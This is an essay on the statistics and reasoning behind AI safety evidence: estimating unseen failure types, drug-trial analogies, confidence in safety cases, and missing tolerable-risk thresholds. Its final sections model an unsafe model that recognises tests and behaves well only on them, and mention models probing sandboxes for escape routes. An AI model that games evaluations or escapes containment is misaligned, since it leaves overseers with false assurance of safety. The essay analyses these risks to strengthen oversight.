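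This is because any of the 40 failures could have been the last to appear, and it would have been a new type only if none of the other 39 shared its type. That is true of 12 of them. If the test had produced 400 failures and still only 12 types seen once, the estimate would be 3%.

Multiplying the estimate by the failure rate gives the chance that the next trial produces a failure of a new type. If the 40 failures came from 10,000 trials, the failure rate is 0.4%, and that chance is 0.4% × 30% = 0.12%. A service with a million uses a day would have about 1,200 failures a day of types that the testers had never seen, as long as use resembles the test.

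With only 40 failures the estimate is rough, and it depends on how finely the testers sort failures into types. If they merge similar types, fewer will appear only once and the estimate will fall, although the system has not changed. Repeating tests also distorts the estimate. If a tester runs every prompt three times and each failure happens all three times, no type will appear only once and the estimate will be zero. The method requires a random sample, so failures from a directed search cannot be used.

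The estimate applies only to the conditions the tests sampled. A record of 40 summer breakdowns contains no information about the kinds that happen only in frost.

### What partial understanding adds

Each of these methods can reveal that a test has left out an important condition, but cannot show that no others remain, because it covers only the groups, factors, measurements or simulated situations that someone has chosen. More searching among those makes it less likely that a condition there has been missed, but it cannot find conditions outside them.

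Even partial knowledge of a mechanism can suggest conditions that nobody has recorded. Miller and colleagues did not know how any of their classifiers recognised a cat, but they had a simple mathematical model of why accuracies on familiar and shifted data fall on a line. The model implied that the line should hold if the shifted data vary in the same pattern as the familiar data. Random noise breaks this pattern because it changes each pixel separately, while neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to vary together. When the researchers made noise that varied in the same pattern as the photographs, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93, which showed that this property of the noise mattered.

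Something similar is possible inside small language models. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that on some tasks models split into two groups depending on their random seed, and one group performed much better than the other. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, traced several such skills to attention patterns, which determine the earlier words a model uses to choose the next one. When they copied these patterns from a model that had just acquired a skill into its previous version, that version gained most of the skill.

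In separate experiments with artificial data, the length of the text and the number of earlier items that mattered could determine whether a model learned a task completely or not at all. This gives testers a reason to vary the distance between related pieces of text. They can also check whether a retrained model has the necessary patterns before relying on its earlier test results. So far, Baherwani and colleagues have shown this only for simple tasks, in language models with up to 410 million parameters, and the larger models acquired the skills more reliably.

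Tools for looking inside models can also fail under unfamiliar conditions. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into simpler features, may help uncover mislabelled training examples but often fail on data unlike the training data. Understanding one mechanism also does not reveal the others, just as a car owner who understands batteries may never think to check for water in the fuel.

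## Whether a good record needs an explanation, in medicine and in AI safety cases

Doctors have long used treatments that nobody could explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and researchers still do not know why lithium helps people with mood disorders. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) argues from such cases that doctors may rely on an AI system they cannot explain if rigorous tests show it to be accurate. If he is right, a good enough record can justify using a system without an explanation of how it works.

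### Medicine without mechanisms

London objects that much of medicine would fail the standard that a computer's advice deserves trust only if someone can justify it from a causal model of the field. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes him describing medicine's knowledge of underlying causes as "in its infancy" and opaque decisions as commonplace. According to *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, he regards medicine as more complex than structural engineering and therefore less complete as a science.

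Causal theories have also misled doctors. *The Deception of Certainty* reports London's point that some therapies were based on a theory that later turned out to be wrong. London concludes that careful trials are often a better guide to cause and effect than the theories meant to explain them.

Much of the support for this argument comes from a cardiology trial. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress extra heartbeats. Survivors with many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, so it seemed reasonable that suppressing those beats would prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, tested whether it did.

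The investigators recruited people who had survived a heart attack and had frequent extra heartbeats. They tried the drugs on each patient and kept only those patients whose extra beats were suppressed by a drug. They then randomly assigned these patients to stay on the drug or take a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which. Debra Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. They had followed the patients for an average of ten months.

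| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths and cardiac arrests from irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other deaths | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients. If they had made no difference, the chance of a gap this large would have been less than one in 5,000. The investigators stopped giving both drugs in 1989, well before the planned end of the trial.

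Every patient in the table had far fewer extra beats after taking a drug, as the theory predicted. But the theory also predicted fewer deaths, and this was wrong because the drugs could themselves set off fatal rhythms. A doctor with 20 patients on the drugs would expect 1.7 deaths in ten months instead of 0.7, a difference they were unlikely to notice in a disease that often kills. An AI developer who counts refusals or flagged replies has a similar problem if those counts do not track the harm that matters.

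### What lets a trial result carry over

The trial shows that a plausible mechanism cannot replace a test of the outcome. Whether doctors can rely on a test without knowing the mechanism depends on which patients they apply the result to. The trial's result concerns damaged hearts, so cardiologists still prescribe flecainide for some rhythm disorders in people whose hearts are otherwise healthy. Several features of drug trials and regulation help doctors apply results safely, but only some of them have equivalents for AI models.

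Randomisation makes the treated and untreated groups alike on average, so a difference in outcome is evidence that the treatment caused it. Developers can randomise more easily than drug companies can, by sending a random share of requests to a new model and the rest to the old one. If harmful replies doubled from one to two per 100,000, about 2.4 million requests to each model would give an 80% chance of detecting the change at 95% confidence. A large service could collect those in days. But such a comparison exposes real users to the new model before anyone knows whether it is more harmful, and most safety tests before release have no comparison group.

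A drug also stays the same for years after its trial, whereas developers may replace an AI model within months. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an organisation building on another company's model may not control when that model changes, and so cannot freeze the version it assessed. Evidence about the old model does not apply to one retrained with the same recipe either, as the 50 copies of ResNet-50 showed.

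Regulators approve a drug for a stated dose and group of patients. A general-purpose model has no standard dose, since one user may ask it a single question and another may let it run for days with access to a company's servers. A developer can set similar bounds by limiting the model's tools, run length and permitted uses. Each limit makes the test results more relevant but also makes the product less general.

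Surveillance after approval can reveal harms that the trials missed. In the early 1980s, American researchers linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. Scientists already knew how aspirin relieves pain, but that knowledge had not led them to expect the danger. AI developers can often search conversations in more detail than drug regulators can follow patients. They may still miss harm that happens after a conversation ends or that looks like an ordinary mistake, much as the deaths from encainide looked like deaths from heart disease.

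A model that reads one kind of X-ray and is never updated could have almost all of these features. London's argument is strong for such a system, but much weaker for an agent whose developer updates it every few weeks and lets customers decide what it does.

### Whether a new population needs a mechanism

London's critics focus on what happens when a system is used in a new setting. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* replies that drug results often hold outside a trial, but a machine-learning model can lose accuracy in another hospital in the same city. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* calls the comparison with drugs misguided and compares AI to radiography machines instead. Hospitals let only specialists operate these machines, because complex tools have failure modes that someone has to control.

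A drug's record is probably more likely to hold in a new setting than a classifier's, because people's bodies are alike in many ways that affect a drug. A doctor in another city relies on this similarity even without knowing how the drug works. We have less reason to assume that a classifier will treat images from a new scanner as it treated images from the old one, because it may have learned to use a feature of the old scanner that no doctor would notice. London's examples therefore depend on some knowledge of mechanism, though much less than a full explanation.

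Philosophers of science have studied the same problem in social policy. *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), by Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie, discusses a nutrition programme that gave food and advice to mothers in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Malnutrition fell there, but a similar programme in Bangladesh had little effect. One explanation is that in many Bangladeshi households, husbands bought the food and mothers-in-law shared it out, so the mothers did not control it. Someone who knew only that the programme had worked in India would have had no reason to check who controlled the food in Bangladesh.

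Daniel Steel described a difficulty with this approach in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Researchers need to study a new population to show that a mechanism works the same way there, but if they can study it well enough, they may not need the old result. His answer is to compare only the steps where a difference is likely. For example, aflatoxin, a poison made by mould, readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. The two species differ mainly in how they neutralise the poison after their bodies have activated it. Humans resemble rats at that step, so the rat results are the better guide. This reasoning requires knowing only that one difference.

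Jeremy Howick, Paul Glasziou and Jeffrey Aronson replied in 2013 that mechanistic knowledge is usually incomplete and that mechanisms can behave paradoxically, as they did with the heart drugs. Another answer to London's critics is to run a new test. A hospital that doubts whether a classifier will work on its patients can, without needing a theory, try it on 1,000 of their old scans.

That answer is convincing when a test takes few resources, failures are common enough to count, and observing one hurts nobody. It fails for rare, severe harms, where the new test would have to be enormous or would itself be dangerous. Safety engineers have traditionally dealt with those harms by analysing how each component can fail. Lee and colleagues explain that engineers cannot fully apply this method to large neural networks because nobody can trace the networks' behaviour to components in the same way.

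### Where a measured rate enters a safety case

Engineers in high-risk industries seldom rely only on a system's record or only on an explanation of how it works. They combine both with other evidence in a safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. The paper uses a British defence standard's definition, which requires a safety case to cover a specific use in a specific environment, much as a drug's approval does.

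Lee and colleagues describe three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "the model cannot perform a given harmful task". Evidence is a fact or test result that supports the claim, and an argument is an explanation of why the evidence is enough.

Suppose a company claims that its agent deletes customers' data without permission in fewer than one session in 10,000. As evidence, it offers 30,000 simulated sessions without such a deletion. By the 3/*n* rule, this gives an upper bound of one in 10,000 at 95% confidence. The company must also argue that the simulated sessions resemble real ones, that the agent has not changed, that the sessions are independent and that the testers would have noticed a deletion. To conclude that the agent is safe enough to release, it must then show that one deletion in 10,000 sessions is tolerable and that other harms are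 under control.

The 95% accounts for chance in the test, but not for the possibility that one of these premises is false. Imagine a 5% chance that the simulation is misleading, in which case the agent deletes data in one session in 100. If the rate is otherwise one in 10,000, the expected rate is

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0006,

or six times the claimed limit. More simulated sessions would not reduce the second term, which makes up most of the total. The lower the rate a company wants to claim, the more its case depends on the quality of the argument instead of the size of the test.

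### Putting a probability on the whole argument

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate how much confidence a safety case deserves. They used Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby in which assessors check the logic before assigning probabilities. Their example comes from a safety case arguing that releasing a model would not create unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can test a model's skill at kinds of attack that do not exist yet, so part of the case relies on noticing new attacks after release and taking the model offline within seven days.

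| What has to be true | Confidence, for illustration |
|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day | 60% |
| The company revises its safety case within five days | 90% |
| The company takes the model offline within one day after that | 80% |

If the three claims are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 43%. Assurance 2.0 also has a more cautious method, which adds up the doubts about each claim. These are 40%, 10% and 20%, or 70% in total, so the confidence is at least 30%. The full example has four more premises, which state why the evidence and the three claims are sufficient. Barrett and colleagues include these in the multiplication and get a confidence of about 20%. The doubts now add up to more than 100%, so the cautious method gives zero.

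Each of the seven premises would need a confidence of about 99.3% for the overall confidence to reach 95%, and this fragment is only a small part of a safety case.

| Number of premises | Overall confidence if each is 99% certain (multiplied) | Same, adding the doubts | Certainty needed in each for 95% overall (multiplied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 93% | 93% | 99.3% |
| 20 | 82% | 80% | 99.7% |
| 50 | 61% | 50% | 99.9% |
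| 100 | 37% | 0% | 99.95% |

A more thorough safety case can therefore score worse, because each premise the writers state explicitly adds its own doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to raise the figures by hand to compensate, but Barrett and colleagues object that these adjustments are subjective and hard for others to reproduce.

Multiplying also ignores causes that the claims share. The same team and budget might support the monitoring, the revision and the shutdown, so that they tend to succeed or fail together. The chance that all three claims are true could then be as high as 60%, the confidence in the weakest. It cannot be lower than 30%, because the chance that at least one claim is false is at most the sum of the individual doubts, 70%, however the claims are related.

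Even the starting numbers are hard to obtain, and the monitoring premise is an example. Developers use monitoring because they cannot foresee new attacks, but to estimate how often it would fail, they would have to know something about those attacks. Barrett and colleagues suspect that this circular problem will recur throughout frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

They tried to make the estimates more consistent by using a version of the Delphi method, in which experts usually give estimates, read one another's reasons and then revise their estimates. Language models took the role of the experts. Using models makes the procedure easier to repeat, but a repeatable estimate can still be wrong, and copies of one model may make the same mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby advise using such probabilities mainly for less critical systems.

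Barrett and colleagues are more confident that searching for doubts is worthwhile. In Assurance 2.0, a defeater is a fact that would undermine part of the argument, such as evidence that a company might not follow its own emergency procedure. The developers must disprove each defeater, change the system or the argument, or openly accept the remaining risk. Because developers want their case to succeed, Barrett and colleagues recommend that outsiders look for flaws too. They cite a review of a missile defence system in which outside assessors discovered a risk of accidental launch.

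### Safe design or a lack of bad results

Safety engineers have criticised how AI researchers adapted their method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, complain that safety cases for frontier models mostly justify release on the grounds that the developer found nothing wrong with the system. An aircraft, they write, is safe because engineers made decisions throughout its development to prevent harm, and a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence. They want a safety case to begin before training, when developers can still change the data or the design, and to continue until the system is retired.

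AI developers can reply that they have less to report about design, because they discover many of a model's abilities only after training. For example, they can remove dangerous material from the training data, but must test the finished model to learn whether this worked. The criticism is still fair for decisions whose effects are better understood, such as whether an agent can reach the internet during training.

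A thorough safety case does not guarantee safety either. Habli and colleagues write that a review after the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in 2006 showed that safety cases can become paperwork that does little for safety. They also acknowledge that critics have found little solid evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation.

Lee and colleagues use reusable templates to try to make the method more suitable for AI. One template is for tasks with no agreed right answer, and compares a new system with the human or software system it would replace. Another deals with model updates, and a third with decisions that depend on a risk threshold. A template can remind developers to check whether an update has invalidated a test, but someone still has to rerun the test and choose the threshold.

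OpenAI adopted part of the engineers' programme after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, called for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

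Under OpenAI's training safety guidelines, someone outside the group that wrote the safety case prepares a dissenting report, and any senior reviewer can veto the run, according to 卜's article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Training stops automatically if nobody answers a high-priority alert in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track whether models recognise tests and should set thresholds that block a run. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company.

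OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to public release. The dissenting report is close to the search for defeaters that Barrett and colleagues recommend, although its author works for the same company. Neither the veto nor the automatic pause depends on an exact failure rate, which is sensible when nobody can measure one. But a reviewer deciding whether a safety case is good enough still needs some idea of how much risk is too much.

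### The missing tolerable rate

Other industries have numerical standards for acceptable risk. The target for airliners is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a one in 10,000 chance of death per year as about the most an industry may impose on a member of the public, and one in a million as broadly acceptable.

Frontier AI developers mostly describe acceptable risk in words rather than numbers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early paper on the subject, treats "safe enough" as meaning that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, which raises the question of what is unacceptable. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model with high capability. The framework sets its levels by what a model can do,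 not by how often the safeguards may fail. The wording may change, since The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the document.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to risks covered by California's frontier AI law and the European Union's AI Act. California's law defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, but it sets no numerical limit on the probability of such an incident. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks developers to define their own criteria for accepting a risk. Barrett and colleagues note that car and aircraft standards specify how much assurance each level of risk requires, while frontier AI has no equivalent.

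Nobody can say whether a test result leaves a safety margin without a limit on how many failures are tolerable. Suppose a model gives a million responses in a test without a serious failure, so the upper confidence bound on its failure rate is three per million. If it will handle a million requests a day, that bound amounts to three serious failures a day. This is about a third of the limit if society would tolerate ten a day, but 90 times the limit if it would tolerate one a month.

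One reason to be wary of numerical limits is that a company cannot verify a limit of one catastrophe in a billion requests by testing, and may be tempted to claim that it has met one. But even a rough limit would show when a test is thousands of times too short. Barrett and colleagues also point out that people may have more confidence in a modest claim, such as that the chance of harm above a given cost is at most a given figure, than in a claim that the system poses no cyber risk. They favour investigating arguments that include such a number from the start.

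On 1 December 2026, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* described a proposal by OpenAI's leaders that developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold. They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The thresholds could determine when a developer has to make a safety case, but perplexity does not measure how often the safeguards fail. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

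### Different evidence with the same weakness

A safety case can support one claim with several kinds of evidence. Lee and colleagues list test results, records from real use, expert judgement, mathematical proof, comparisons with other systems and mechanistic findings. People usually hope that each kind will make up for gaps in the others. OpenAI applies the same idea to safeguards, using several layers so that if one fails, another can prevent harm.

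How much this helps depends on whether the pieces of evidence or the safeguards could fail for the same reason. In the seven-day example, every claim had to hold, and shared causes of failure could make that more likely than multiplying the separate probabilities suggests. A case that relies on backups fails only if all of them fail at once, which shared causes make more likely than multiplication suggests.

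Suppose a developer thinks a model has a 50% chance of being unsafe. A safe model passes every test, while an unsafe one has a 10% chance of passing any single test. If the tests are independent, each pass greatly reduces the chance that the model is unsafe. Now suppose an unsafe model has a 5% chance of recognising all the tests and behaving well on them. Otherwise, it passes each test independently about 5.3% of the time, so its overall chance of passing any single test is still 10%.

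| Tests passed | Chance that the model is unsafe, independent tests | Same, if it may recognise all the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.8% |

More tests would never bring the right-hand figure below about 4.8%. The developer cannot detect the problem from the results, which look the same in both columns. Conservative Bayesian inference can allow for uncertainty about the prior, but it does not remove this dependence between tests.

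Many of the methods used on language models share assumptions in this way. If one language model grades invented scenarios, replayed conversations and monitoring in daily use, its mistakes can affect all three sources of evidence. If all three depend on reading the tested model's reasoning, they can all miss what that reasoning leaves out. OpenAI tests its sandboxes, the closed environments that contain its models, by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. Those models may overlook a weak point that a later model finds.

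Barrett and colleagues suggest giving extra credit to two sources of evidence only if someone can argue that they rely on sufficiently different mechanisms. To check this, developers can list the assumptions each piece of evidence depends on and look for any that are shared. For instance, having people check a sample of replies by hand would remove the dependence on an automated judge, but not the risk that the model recognised the test.

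Inspecting the model's internals could help with that risk. If an inspection caught 80% of the unsafe models that recognise every test, and raised no false alarms, a clean result after three passed tests would reduce the chance that the model is unsafe from 4.8% to about 1%. Nobody has shown that an inspection can do this for a commercial model, and estimates from model internals have so far worked mainly on small networks and simple events. But even a fairly unreliable inspection would add more to this safety case than another thousand tests that the model could recognise.
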